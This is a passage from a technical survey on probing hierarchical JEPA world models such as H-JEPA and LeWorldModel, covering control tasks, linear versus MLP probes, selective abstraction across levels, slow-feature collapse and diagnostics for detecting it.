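Retraining the whole model from different random seeds tests whether a difference between levels comes from the method or from one particular network. Refitting the probe on the same network does not test this. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) shows how much results can vary between seeds, though for planning rather than probing. On the seed used in the original LeWorldModel paper, average success over four tasks was 85.8% for LeWorldModel and 90.5% for Fast LeWorldModel. Over seven seeds, the averages fell to 81.2%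 and 85.7%. The gap remained, but comparing LeWorldModel's result on the original seed with Fast LeWorldModel's seven-seed average could have hidden it.

The published LeWorldModel probe errors include a spread, such as 0.052 ± 0.149 for the agent's location on Push-T. Since the spread is nearly three times the mean, it appears to describe variation between test samples. It doesn't measure how much the score would change if someone retrained the model.

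### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers in language processing had already worried that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this by giving every distinct word a random label and training the probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

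Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of the language model ELMo identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. They did not determine which layer represented parts of speech better.

World models have no words to label at random, so the control task needs another target that recurs across episodes. Giving each episode a random label would not work, because the data is split by episode and any probe would fail on test labels it had never seen. In TwoRoom, for example, a researcher could divide the floor into 100 squares, assign each a random number and train the probe to predict the number of the square the dot is in. A linear probe should score close to zero because the numbers follow no pattern. An MLP that scores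 well must have memorized each square's number, and it could use the same flexibility to construct a variable that the state does not represent directly.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the best probe for measuring how much information a representation contains is the most accurate one, because a weaker probe gives a looser lower bound. Their argument also implies that a representation cannot contain more information about a variable than the encoder's input does, so an unrestricted probe's accuracy is little evidence of what the encoder has achieved.

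The objection is especially strong for hierarchical models, because losing information can raise selectivity. Suppose probes on level 1 score 0.99 for the dot's position and 0.60 on the random squares. If level 2 represents position more coarsely, its probes might score 0.90 and 0.20. Level 2 would then have a selectivity of 0.70, compared with 0.39 for level 1, although it holds less information about position. The control score is best used for comparing probes on the same level, for instance to choose the number of hidden units, and not for ranking the levels.

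(Zhang uses the similar term "selectivity gap" for the R-squared of an MLP probe minus that of a linear one. That measures how much a variable's recovery depends on a non-linear probe and involves no control task.)

### Linear and MLP probes on Push-T

The choice of probe can change which model looks better. Fast LeWorldModel predicts the states one to five steps ahead directly from the current state and the planned actions, where LeWorldModel has to predict one step at a time. Gao and Xu probed it on Push-T following the same protocol as Maes and colleagues. The table combines the mean squared errors from the two papers:

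| Variable | Model | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | DINO-WM | 1.888 | 0.003 |
| | PLDM | 0.090 | 0.014 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| | Fast LeWorldModel | 0.048 | 0.001 |
| Block's location | DINO-WM | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| | PLDM | 0.122 | 0.011 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.029 | 0.001 |
| | Fast LeWorldModel | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| Block's angle | DINO-WM | 0.050 | 0.009 |
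| | PLDM | 0.446 | 0.056 |
| | LeWorldModel | 0.187 | 0.021 |
| | Fast LeWorldModel | 0.314 | 0.009 |

A linear probe recovers the block's angle more accurately from LeWorldModel than from Fast LeWorldModel, while an MLP probe does the reverse. Gao and Xu conclude that Fast LeWorldModel retains the angle more accurately but in a less linear form. They attribute this to the training objective, which requires predictions over several horizons and so rewards keeping details that affect later contact and motion. *Sub-JEPA* (2026), which changes a different part of the training loss, found a milder version of the same pattern. Its results for the block's angle are slightly worse than LeWorldModel's under a linear probe, but the gap closes under an MLP.

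A linear probe may have difficulty predicting the block's angle because the angle jumps from 360° to 0° as the block completes a turn, and a weighted sum of smoothly changing entries cannot reproduce that jump. Using the angle's sine and cosine as targets would show whether the difficulty comes from the state or from the encoding of the angle.

DINO-WM's linear probe has a large error for the agent's location, but its predictions correlate closely with the truth, so this also looks like a problem with the probe. The squared error varies fairly little between samples (± 0.500), and if the targets have unit variance, a constant offset of about 1.4 standard deviations would produce these numbers. The state would then represent location almost linearly, and most of the error would come from a badly fitted constant or a difference between the fitting and test data.

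Neither probe's ranking of the models by how well the angle could be decoded matched their planning results. On the original seed, LeWorldModel and Fast LeWorldModel both succeeded in 96% of Push-T trials. Showing that a model uses a decoded variable requires an intervention.

### What a change between levels means

The same distinction applies when one model's levels take the place of different models. Suppose a researcher fits both kinds of probe for a fast variable at levels 1 and 2:

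| Linear score from level 1 to level 2 | MLP score | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | Level 2 keeps the variable in a less linear form |
| Falls | Falls | Level 2 has lost information, or stores it in a form this MLP cannot recover |
| Rises | Stays the same | Level 2 makes the variable easier to read |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Level 2 keeps the variable in a similar form |

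A drop in the linear score is therefore not enough to claim selective abstraction. In Breakout, a linear probe on one of DIAMOND's decoder layers gave an R-squared of −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position, while an MLP probe on the same layer gave 0.91. With only the linear score, Zhang would have had to conclude that the layer no longer encoded the ball's horizontal position.

A drop in the MLP score is stronger evidence, but too little data or too small a network can also cause it. Increasing both can show whether the level 2 score rises to match the level 1 score. If it plateaus well below, the variable is probably missing from level 2, or at least hard for later parts of the model to extract.

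MLP probes do little to distinguish models when a variable is easy to recover. On Push-T, most of the MLP errors are below 0.02, while the linear errors differ widely. A linear probe may therefore show that two levels organise a variable differently even when both retain it.

### Reporting checklist

A study that compares levels should give readers enough to check for each of these errors:

- The number of episodes, ticks and frames in the fitting, validation and test sets, and whether any episode appears in more than one set.
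- The autocorrelation time of each target and each level's state, with the effective sample size for each pair.
- The latent size at each level, and the type, width, penalty and number of weights of each probe.
- Linear and MLP scores for every variable at every level, as both NMSE and correlation.
- The range of scores with targets swapped between episodes, and how many swaps it covers.
- Scores for an untrained network with the same clocks, for raw observations covering the same frames, and for elapsed time alone.
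- The control-task score of any MLP probe, for each width tried.
- The number of separately trained models, with the spread between models kept apart from the spread between test samples.
- The difference in score between levels, with an interval obtained by resampling whole episodes.

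## What probes at each level have found

H-JEPA provides the most direct published test of what each level of a hierarchical world model represents. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to four levels, fitted the same kind of probe to every level and compared how well the probes recovered slow and fast variables. In two navigation tasks, the fast variable became harder to recover at higher levels, while the agent's position stayed easy to recover. Selective abstraction would produce this pattern, but some other features of the design might also produce it.

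### How H-JEPA builds its levels

Level 1 is a LeWorldModel, whose encoder is a small vision transformer. The latent vector has 192 entries in three of the four simulated environments and 384 in AntMaze, where 256 come from the image and 128 from the robot's body state.

Each level above level 1 has its own encoder, predictor and compressed version of the actions. The encoder is a two-layer network that takes one latent state from the level below and outputs another, apparently of the same length. With a stride of 2, each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below. H-JEPA has a separate latent space at each level. HWM, an earlier hierarchical model that Zhang and colleagues use as a baseline, also predicts over several horizons, but its levels share one latent space, so an upper level cannot drop anything that level 1 keeps.

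All the levels train together on a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\tau=1}^{3}\big\lVert F^{(\ell)}(z^{(\ell)}_{1:\tau},\, a^{(\ell)}_{1:\tau}) - z^{(\ell)}_{\tau+1}\big\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z^{(\ell)})\right).$$

Here $F^{(\ell)}$ is the level's predictor, which receives up to three true states and the corresponding actions, and $Z^{(\ell)}$ is the batch of latent states at that level. No term involves reconstructing pixels. The SIGReg term keeps the latent states spread out by projecting the batch onto 1,024 random directions and penalising any difference between each set of projections and a standard normal distribution. If the projections were standard normal in every direction, the states would have the same variance in every direction and no correlations between their entries.

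The prediction loss and SIGReg together favour predictable content in the upper levels. Suppose one entry of an upper state is a mixture $\alpha p + \beta q$ of a slow variable $p$ and a fast variable $q$, which are independent and have unit variance. SIGReg pushes the entry towards unit variance, so $\alpha^2 + \beta^2 = 1$. If the level can predict $p$ with an error of 0.05 and $q$ with an error of 0.8, and the predictor can separate them, the error for the entry is $0.05\alpha^2 + 0.8\beta^2$. An equal mixture has an error of 0.425, and the error is smallest when $\beta = 0$. Without SIGReg, the encoder could reduce the error just by shrinking $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

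We should not expect this pressure to remove all fast detail from an upper level. A position in a maze is only two numbers, and SIGReg discourages the encoder from filling 384 entries with copies of them. The encoder can add non-linear functions of position, such as whether the robot is on a particular patch of floor, but the smaller the patch, the harder this is to predict. At some point, a piece of fast detail may be easier to predict than an even finer function of position.

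### The probes and their data

Each probe is a two-layer MLP with 512 hidden units. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate one for each variable at each level, on frozen latent states, and repeated the whole procedure for three models trained from different seeds. They used these amounts of data:

| Environment | Transitions for fitting | Transitions for scoring | Size of each target |
|---|---|---|---|
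| FourRoomDistractors | 160,000 | 40,000 | Agent's position 2; distractor's position 2 |
| AntMaze | 500,000 | 50,000 | Position 2; body state 27 |
| Push-T | 250,000 | 2,500 | Agent's position 2 and velocity 2; block's position 2 and orientation 2 |
| OGBench Cube | 250,000 | 40,000 | Cube's position 3 and orientation 6; gripper's position 3, yaw 2 and opening 2; joint positions 6 and velocities 6 |

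The paper gives no sample sizes for the humanoid dataset or for DROID, although both appear in the comparison across datasets. The block's orientation and the gripper's yaw each take two numbers, presumably a sine and a cosine.

Judging by its size, the scoring data seems to consist of whole validation episodes that the world model never saw. Cube has 200 validation episodes of 200 steps, which makes exactly 40,000 transitions, and Push-T has 21 averaging about 125 steps, or roughly 2,600 transitions. These validation sets are far too small to supply the 250,000 fitting transitions as well, so most of those probably came from the world model's own training episodes, even though the paper describes the probing set as held out. This shouldn't affect comparisons between levels much, because every level uses the same frames. A bigger limitation for Push-T is that its scores depend on only about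 20 episodes.

### Results on AntMaze and FourRoomDistractors

In the four-level AntMaze models, the robot's body state became harder to recover with depth, but its position could be recovered accurately at all four levels. In FourRoomDistractors, the distractor's position became harder to recover with depth, while the agent's position remained accurately recoverable at every level. Zhang and colleagues graph the scores without printing the NMSE values, and their claims are more about the direction of the change than its size.

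After training the world model, Zhang and colleagues also trained decoders to draw the image from a single latent state. In AntMaze, the legs become less distinct in images decoded from higher levels. In FourRoomDistractors, the blue distractor fades while the red agent remains visible. The images agree with the probes but add little independent evidence, because they come from the same latent states. They can also overstate what a latent state retains. Zhang and colleagues say the upper levels retain the layout of the maze in AntMaze, which stays visible in the decoded images, but the maze is the same in every episode, so a decoder could learn to draw its walls from the robot's position alone.

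Probe error rose with depth for body state but not for position. The rise alone would be unremarkable, because almost any further processing loses some information. Each upper state depends only on a single state from the level below, so even an ideal probe could not improve with depth.

Probe error can also rise while the information is still present. H-JEPA's encoders add no noise, so an encoder could shrink the body state to a thousandth of its original scale without deleting it. A probe with limited data and training might then fail to recover it. For planning, it may hardly matter whether the body state is shrunk or deleted, because the planner measures distances between latent states and such a small component would barely affect them.

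### Other differences between the slow and fast variables

The contrast in AntMaze may not be due to speed alone, because body state has 27 dimensions and position has only two. An encoder that lost information indiscriminately might well damage body state more than position, particularly if some of the 27 dimensions are hard to recover in the first place.

The variables also reach the model by different routes. Position is available only from the image, while body state has its own 128 entries in the level-1 vector. If the level-2 encoder gave those entries little weight, all of the body state would become hard to recover at once, except for what the 64 by 64 image shows of the robot's pose. Training may have led the encoder to do this because body state is hard to predict, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but having separate entries also makes body state unusually easy to drop. Training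 a version on images alone would show whether the state of the legs is still hard to recover when pose and position both come from the image.

FourRoomDistractors avoids both problems because each target is a pair of coordinates and both dots come from the same image. It seems to be the better evidence for selection, but not for selection by speed, because the distractor also teleports and ignores the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the distractor's loss to the teleports, which make its position harder to predict over long horizons.

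A shortage of training data probably doesn't explain either result. Each training clip must fit inside one episode, and deeper models need longer clips, so they have fewer clips to train on. But the four-level models for these two environments still had 73% as many clips per epoch as a single-level model. An undertrained upper level would probably also lose some accuracy on position.

### Selective abstraction across datasets

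Zhang and colleagues trained two-level models on six datasets to see when the effect occurs. They compared the change in probe error from level 1 to level 2 with the frequency gap, which is the ratio of the fastest variable's typical frequency to the slowest's.

| Datasets | Frequency gap | Fast variable at level 2 | Slow variable at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, FourRoomDistractors, humanoid | 3.1 to 12.7 | Harder to recover | About as recoverable as at level 1 |
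| Push-T, Cube, DROID | 1.2 to 1.6 | Little change | Little change |

Each variable is compared only with itself at the other level. This is sensible because absolute errors differ between datasets, especially on DROID's natural video, and so do the probes. Within any one model, the probes for the two levels match.

The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only six datasets. If the effect were unrelated to the gap, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that the three datasets that show it would have the largest gaps. No dataset has a gap between 1.6 and 3.1, so the comparison cannot show whether the effect begins at a threshold or grows steadily with the gap.

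The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to frequency. The datasets with small gaps all involve manipulating objects, while the others involve moving around, and their fast variable is either a moving body or a distractor. The DROID models also need an extra loss term, without which they lose track of the robot. This term trains each level to infer the action from two successive states, which directly rewards level 2 for keeping the arm's motion. It could therefore explain the lack of selective abstraction on DROID regardless of the frequency gap.

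The small-gap datasets are also a weak test of the theory, since no variable in them changes much faster than the rest. In these datasets, however, level 2 kept the cube's orientation and the arm's joint positions about as well as level 1 did, so adding another encoder does not by itself explain the loss of body state in AntMaze.

A better test would vary one property of a single environment and keep the rest fixed. In FourRoomDistractors, for example, a researcher could vary how often the distractor teleports, from every 10 steps to every 1,000, and train a model on each version. If predictability over a level's horizon matters, higher levels should represent the distractor as teleports become rarer. Varying the distractor's speed between teleports instead would show whether speed has a separate effect. The Clockwork VAE experiment with faster and slower digits also varied one property this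 way, but it measured how much information each level held, not which variables it represented.

For AntMaze, Zhang and colleagues trained separate two-level models on episodes in which the robot wandered in random directions and on episodes in which it headed for a goal. Adding level 2 raised planning success from 11% to 21% with the goal-directed data but lowered it from 18% to 11% with the wandering data. They conclude that level 2 could not form a useful temporal abstraction from wandering, because those episodes lack structure over long periods. They inferred this from planning results, and probes could check it. If they are right, level 2 of the model trained on wandering should keep less information about the robot's position, or more about its legs, than level 2 of the other model.

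### What happens above level 2 on Push-T

The comparison across datasets stops at level 2, so it doesn't show whether the variables in Push-T and Cube survive at levels 3 and 4.

In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained H-JEPA with its official settings and tested its original planner alongside faster, learned ones. With four levels, none of the planners succeeded in more than 1.2% of Push-T trials. They attribute this to the top level's 40-step predictions, which they consider too coarse to capture the contacts between the agent and the block. Zhang and colleagues instead suspect a lack of data, since Push-T's short episodes give the four-level model only 14% as many training clips as a single-level one.

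One result favours the second explanation. When Zhang and colleagues planned with level 1 alone, the four-level model succeeded in 1.3% of trials and the three-level model in 30.7%. Level 1 predicts only five steps ahead in both models, so the coarseness of level 4 cannot have affected planning directly. It could still have affected training, because errors at the upper levels are also used to train the encoders below them. Probing all four levels for the block's position would help separate the explanations. If the position is already hard to recover at level 1, something went wrong with training as a whole, but if it is hard to recover only at level 4, the long horizon is a better explanation.

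### Controls the study lacks

Zhang and colleagues don't report probing untrained encoders, or random upper levels on top of the trained level 1. A random two-layer network that doesn't shorten the vector would probably preserve both variables fairly well. If it did, this control would strengthen their conclusion.

They also report only MLP probes. Linear probes could show whether position becomes easier to read at higher levels. Reporting how much of each level's variance position accounts for would also help, since distances between states depend on variance, not on what a flexible probe can extract.

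Another problem is that the levels of H-JEPA differ in depth as well as timescale, since a level-4 state has passed through three more encoders than a level-1 state. Networks with no hierarchy of timescales can also represent different things at different depths. *What, Where, and How* (2026) probed video models layer by layer and found that camera motion was largely recoverable a fifth of the way through the network, while anomaly detection peaked in deep layers. On a test of intuitive physics, the probes stayed near chance at every layer. To separate depth from timescale in H-JEPA, a researcher could train the same stack of encoders with a stride of 1 throughout, so that every level predicts equally far ahead. If the top level still lost the fast variable, the longer horizon would not be needed to explain the loss.

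Training a hierarchy could push some fast detail out of level 1, because upper-level errors also adjust the level-1 encoder. The drop from level 1 to level 2 would then understate how much fast detail is lost in total. Running the same probes on level 1 and on a separately trained LeWorldModel would show whether this happens. It would also be useful to probe HWM, since its single latent space has to serve both short and long predictions.

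### Selection without memory

H-JEPA's upper levels represent slower content but do not retain it over time. With a window of 1, the level-4 state depends only on the current observation. If the camera briefly failed and returned a black image, every level of H-JEPA would immediately lose the robot's position, whereas the top level of Clockwork VAE could still hold information from its last update.

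The predictors receive up to three states in training. When the model plans, however, Zhang and colleagues give every level only the current observation and the goal, and each prediction uses only the latest state, so earlier observations don't affect the plan. The probe results therefore show which parts of the current scene an upper level represents. They don't show whether slow levels preserve information for longer, which was one of the original reasons for building them.

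Testing whether a state stores information requires a variable that was visible in earlier observations but is hidden in the current one. In Fujii and Murata's robot tasks, for example, a pot may be empty or hold a red or blue ball, and the camera cannot show which when the lid is on. Their model has a slow state with memory, and its planner predicts that state at the end of each candidate action. After the camera has recorded a ball going in and the lid closing, a probe for the ball's colour should do well on the slow state if the colour is stored there, and no better than chance on the current image.

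### Other models from 2025 and 2026

H-JEPA seems to be the only hierarchical world model from these two years with published probe scores for slow and fast variables at each level, though other papers could easily have such scores in an appendix. The closest precedent is the older speech version of Clockwork VAE, whose result for the speaker's gender was less encouraging.

Li and colleagues independently tested H-JEPA's planning, but did not repeat the probes. With the original type of planner, their three-level AntMaze models succeeded in 58.7% of trials, compared with 73.3% for Zhang and colleagues. Their four-level models succeeded in 62.0%, compared with 63.3%. The 30 models they trained, across four environments and three seeds, would be convenient for repeating the probes.

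Their results also show why planning success is a poor substitute for probing. On AntMaze, a learned planner raised the two-level models' success rate from 45.3% to 78.7% without changing the world models. The latent states came from the same encoders in both cases, so the low original score was weak evidence of what those states contained.

Evidence for other hierarchies tends to be more indirect. *HCLSM* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes a model with three levels, intended for continuous physics, discrete events and abstract goals. After training on 206 Push-T episodes, the paper reports the model's prediction error, plots of when it detects events, and two-dimensional plots of how its states change over time. In the run that used the full training procedure, those two dimensions accounted for 33.5% of the variance. The states follow smooth paths with occasional turns, but they could do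 so while representing almost anything. It is still unknown whether the goal level represents anything like a goal, and probing it for the block's target or the stage of the task would be a reasonable first test.

A level intended to be slow may not be slow in practice. *Attention is Just Another Name for Coupling?* (2026) describes a language model with a slow path whose memory length could change during training. The memory length shrank to about two tokens (words or pieces of words), so the path behaved much like the fast one. The remedy was to average the input over fixed blocks, so that the slow state can change at most once per block.

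## When the slow level stores the wrong thing

A slow level can predict accurately and hold plenty of information, yet contain nothing that helps an agent act. If scenes differ between episodes, a model trained without reconstruction can reach a very low loss by encoding only what stays constant within an episode, such as the wall behind a robot. Zhang and colleagues call this slow-feature collapse. Unlike an unused level, whose KL is near zero, a collapsed state contains a lot of information about the scene, so a probe for a slow variable may score very well on it.

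### How a model can reach zero loss without representing the agent

Zhang and colleagues divide what a camera records into three kinds of content:

- The background stays the same throughout an episode, differs between episodes and is visible in any single frame.
- The foreground is whatever the agent controls, such as a robot arm. Its next position depends on its current position, the action and some chance, for example when a grasped object slips.
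- Distractors move unpredictably and do not respond to the agent's actions, like a person walking past.

SIGReg and most other regularisers for JEPAs depend only on the distribution of single states, pooled over the dataset, and not on which state followed which. Zhang and colleagues prove that no regulariser of this kind can exclude the collapse. In plain steps, and assuming that scenes vary so finely that no two episodes share one, the argument is:

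1. Choose any distribution of latent states that the regulariser does not penalise. For SIGReg, this is the standard normal distribution.
2. Give every scene its own number between 0 and 1, so that the numbers are spread evenly.
3. Convert each number into a latent vector, so that the vectors follow the chosen distribution. One number is enough for a vector of any length, because we can deal out its decimal digits among the entries.
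4. Let the encoder recognise the scene in each frame and output that scene's vector. The regulariser's penalty is then zero.
5. The vector never changes within an episode, so a predictor that copies its input and ignores the action makes no errors.

The prediction error and the penalty are now both zero, and the state contains nothing about the agent. The first step works for any distribution, so switching to another regulariser of the same kind would not help. Ruling out the collapse requires a term that compares states from different moments.

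Real datasets have a finite number of scenes, so a collapsed state can take only finitely many values. But DROID has 74,530 episodes, and a training batch of 256 clips is far too small for a normality test to detect this. The construction fails if every episode has the same background, because the collapsed state is then a single vector, which SIGReg penalises. H-JEPA's simulated environments have fixed scenes, so the construction fails there.

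The proof shows that collapse is possible, but not that training will lead to it. When the foreground's motion is partly random, encoding it adds prediction error, so encoding the background instead gives a lower error. If the actions fully determine the motion, encoding the foreground adds no error either, and the outcome depends on which solution training reaches.

### The three-dot experiment

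Sobal and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022). Besides the dot on a noisy background, they made 17-frame videos of three dots, each in its own colour channel. The first dot follows actions that the model receives as input. The second moves similarly, but the model does not receive its actions. The third stays still during each video but changes position from one video to the next.

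After training, they encoded only the first frame and ran the predictor forward through the 16 actions. A linear probe then had to recover each dot's position from the predicted states. The table shows root mean squared errors, on a square with sides of length 1:

| Training method | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
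| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised on the positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

VICReg, like SIGReg, regularises the distribution of single states. SimCLR pulls together the predicted and encoded states of the same moment and pushes apart those from different videos. The inverse dynamics term, which H-JEPA's DROID models also use, infers actions.

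The VICReg model located the stationary dot well and the other two poorly. Its NMSE, relative to guessing the centre, was about 0.05 for the stationary dot and 0.83 for the controlled one. Inverse dynamics reversed this, with about 0.89 and 0.01 respectively.

Zhang and colleagues cite 0.235 as the chance level, but in the original results it is the untrained network's error on the controlled dot. VICReg training therefore made the dot harder to recover than it was in the untrained network. Guessing the centre gives an error of 0.304. The untrained network probably does better than that because its predictor still receives the actions, and some of that information survives the random weights.

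For the random dot, even the supervised network had an error of 0.180, because the first frame shows where the dot starts but nothing shows where it goes next. SimCLR's errors for both moving dots are also close to 0.180. The SimCLR model may have kept the dots' starting positions and failed only to apply the actions, which would be a milder fault than discarding the dots. Probing the encoder's states as well as the predicted ones would help show which happened.

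Predictability alone doesn't explain why the VICReg model lost the controlled dot. The dot moves exactly as its actions specify, except that it stops at the edges, so a good predictor could follow it without error. Copying a constant is presumably easier to learn than adding up actions.

Reconstruction preserved both the controlled and the stationary dot because omitting either would increase the pixel error. In a hierarchy, however, reconstruction encourages the model to keep information somewhere, but not at any particular level. Clockwork VAE's top level could hold only wall textures as long as level 1 held the rest.

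### Collapse with varied scenes

Zhang and colleagues measured the share of latent variance that comes from differences between episodes' average states. It was 75% on DROID, which has varied scenes, and 28% on Cube, where the scene barely varies. The DROID figure probably comes from a model trained with inverse dynamics, because the share in fully collapsed models was above 98%.

DROID has no simulator, so Zhang and colleagues score a plan by how closely the robot hand's path matches an expert's. A score of 100% means the paths are the same, 0% means the plan is no better than keeping the arm still, and a negative score means it is worse. They trained single-level models without the inverse-dynamics term at five strengths of SIGReg, with three seeds each, and all 15 collapsed. Stronger SIGReg only delayed the collapse. At the strongest setting, the score peaked at 8% and ended at −81%, while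 a model with the inverse-dynamics term reached 31%.

Another set of runs used a much larger SIGReg weight. Without inverse dynamics, the plans still scored close to zero, although the latent states varied in many directions. So a high effective rank, a common measure of how many directions a representation uses, does not rule out slow-feature collapse.

All these runs concern level 1. Slower levels seem more vulnerable, because the agent becomes harder to predict over a longer interval while the background stays just as easy to predict. But Zhang and colleagues do not report any case where level 2 collapsed and level 1 did not, and they measured about the same between-episode share at both levels. Sobal and colleagues had suggested using hierarchy to capture slow and fast features together, but on DROID, H-JEPA still relies on inverse dynamics at both levels.

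DROID differs from Cube in much more than its backgrounds. In *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the background alone by placing a random photograph behind the robot in each Cube episode. LeWorldModel's planning success fell from 74% to 52%. An MLP probe's error rose from 2.7 to 13.0 cm for the robot's position and from 1.3 to 10.5 cm for the cube's. This is good evidence that varied backgrounds are enough to cause the problem. The model still solved about half of the tasks, which suggests that collapse can be partial.

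A related failure can occur when very little of the image responds to the agent. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a small disc pushes small objects, and random actions change only about 0.4% of the image per prediction. LeWorldModel succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. A probe for the disc's position was off by 163 pixels, about the same as guessing the average position. The objects' positions were not recoverable either, although they seldom change, so the model had not stored everything that changes slowly. With lighter objects and a larger, faster disc, 1.65% of the image changed per prediction, and the same type of model succeeded in 53% of trials.

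### What inverse dynamics costs and leaves unsolved

The inverse-dynamics loss at a given level is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{idm}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{d_a}\,\big\lVert I(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \big\rVert^2,$$

where $I$ is the network that guesses the action, $d_a$ is the number of values in an action and $T$ is the number of states in the clip. In a collapsed model the two states are identical and reveal only the scene, so the best guess is the average action for that scene. If the actions have unit variance and do not depend on the scene, the loss is at least 1. Zhang and colleagues multiply it by 100 at level 1 and 50 at level 2, so collapse is very expensive. At level 2, the network has to recover the compressed action.

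SIGReg can also discourage collapse slightly if all the frames of a clip are included in the same normality test, because a collapsed clip then contributes many copies of one state. The 15 collapsed runs used this version, but their SIGReg weights were so small that the extra penalty was only about 0.001, assuming eight states per clip. These runs therefore provide little evidence about the effect of a much larger weight.

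Strohm and colleagues tested whether the action information itself improves success. Adding inverse dynamics raised success in their pushing game from 0.3% to 34.8%. When they shuffled the actions between training examples, which kept the extra network but gave it the wrong targets, success was only 0.2%.

The main drawback is that every training clip needs action labels. A world model that predicts the results of actions needs them anyway, so the requirement matters most to researchers who want to train on ordinary video. They could try to infer the actions with a latent action model, which learns a code for whatever changed between frames. But in *Segment to Focus* (2026), when the loss covered the whole image, the code also had to carry information about a moving background video and camera shake. Restricting the loss to the agent's pixels avoided this, but requires a mask of the agent.

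Other methods change what the model compares. *MotionJEPA* adds a regulariser on the embeddings of difference images, in which static content cancels out. Chen and colleagues train the predicted change in latent state to match the true next frame better than other frames from the same episode, which all share one background. This training raised success on Cube with random backgrounds from 52% to 78%. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), which relies on inverse dynamics to prevent collapse, also reached 78% in their comparison.

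Inverse dynamics does not penalise distractors, so they may stay in the latent state. It may even favour a distractor that moves with the agent, such as the arm's shadow. It also does not directly reward keeping things that don't help identify the action, such as an object the robot has yet to touch.

The lost stationary dot is an example, but that model had no regulariser to spread out its states. Such a regulariser would have rewarded keeping the dot. Strohm and colleagues kept one, SIGReg, and the objects' positions became recoverable along with the disc's. The two terms therefore seem to work better together, though neither specifically preserves information about the objects that matter to a task.

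### Checking a trained model for collapse

Suppose a researcher probes both levels of a model for the colour of the table and the angle of the robot's elbow. Level 1 holds both, but level 2 has collapsed and holds only the colour. The scores would look exactly like selective abstraction, and a probe for colour alone would show no problem. H-JEPA's AntMaze result avoids this weakness because the robot's position changes during an episode, though slowly. At least one of the slow targets in a probing study should also change during an episode.

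A probe can get a misleadingly high score even when its target changes during an episode. A recurrent upper level could store the robot's starting position, from which a probe could predict later positions fairly well. Subtracting each episode's mean from both the states and the targets removes this advantage and reduces the states of a fully collapsed model to zeros. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) includes a similar warning that position probes can score well whether or not velocity is identifiable from the latent state.

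The within-episode share of latent variance needs no labels:

$$\chi = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t - \bar z_{\text{episode}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t - \bar z\rVert^2}.$$

The numerator of chi measures how far states lie from the mean of their own episode, and the denominator measures how far they lie from the mean of the whole dataset. Chi was between 0.008 and 0.016 in the collapsed DROID runs that lasted more than 50 epochs, and 0.12 in the model with inverse dynamics.

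Chi has no universal threshold because its value depends on the data. A healthy upper level that held only the robot's position would have roughly the same chi as the position itself, so the true position's chi is a useful reference. Levels that tick rarely also need a correction. With only two states per episode, the average in the numerator is about half its true value if successive states are otherwise unrelated. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ fixes this.

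Action sensitivity tests whether the predictor uses the actions. Zhang and colleagues run the predictor with the true actions and again with actions from another episode, then measure the relative change in the prediction. The change was below 0.05 in all 15 collapsed runs and 0.28 with inverse dynamics. For an upper level, the researcher should swap the actions over that level's whole stride. This check does not apply to Clockwork VAE, which has no actions.

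Strohm and colleagues instead try 32 random actions from each state. They divide the variance of the predictions by the predictions' mean squared distance from the current state. Of their 28 trained configurations, all those with a ratio below about 0.05 failed at planning, but success rates above that value ranged from 1% to 83%. The two measures use different scales, so the similar cut-offs are probably a coincidence.

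A model can pass both checks and still plan badly. Zhang and colleagues replaced inverse dynamics with a reward for any change between successive states. At the smallest weight, chi was 0.17 and action sensitivity was 0.30, both slightly higher than with inverse dynamics, but the plans scored only 2%. Larger weights raised chi to 0.84 and 0.92 without improving the plans. A high chi may mean the state is full of distractors.

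Probes for scene identity and the agent's state show what the variance contains. Scene identity on held-out episodes needs a matching test, because a classifier cannot name scenes it never saw in training. The test counts how often the nearest neighbour of an episode's first frame, among the last frames of all episodes, comes from the same episode. The agent's state needs an ordinary probe whose target changes within the episode.

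| Scene identity | Agent's state | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | Recoverable | The level holds both |
| Recoverable | Not recoverable | Slow-feature collapse, unless only fast parts of the agent's state are missing |
| Not recoverable | Recoverable | The level has discarded the background |
| Not recoverable | Not recoverable | The level is unused, holds something else, or the probes are too weak |

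Storing the background as well as the agent does little direct harm to planning. If the goal image comes from the same scene, the background largely cancels out when the planner compares the current state with the goal. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the background takes up capacity in the latent state, leaving less for the arm.

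## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

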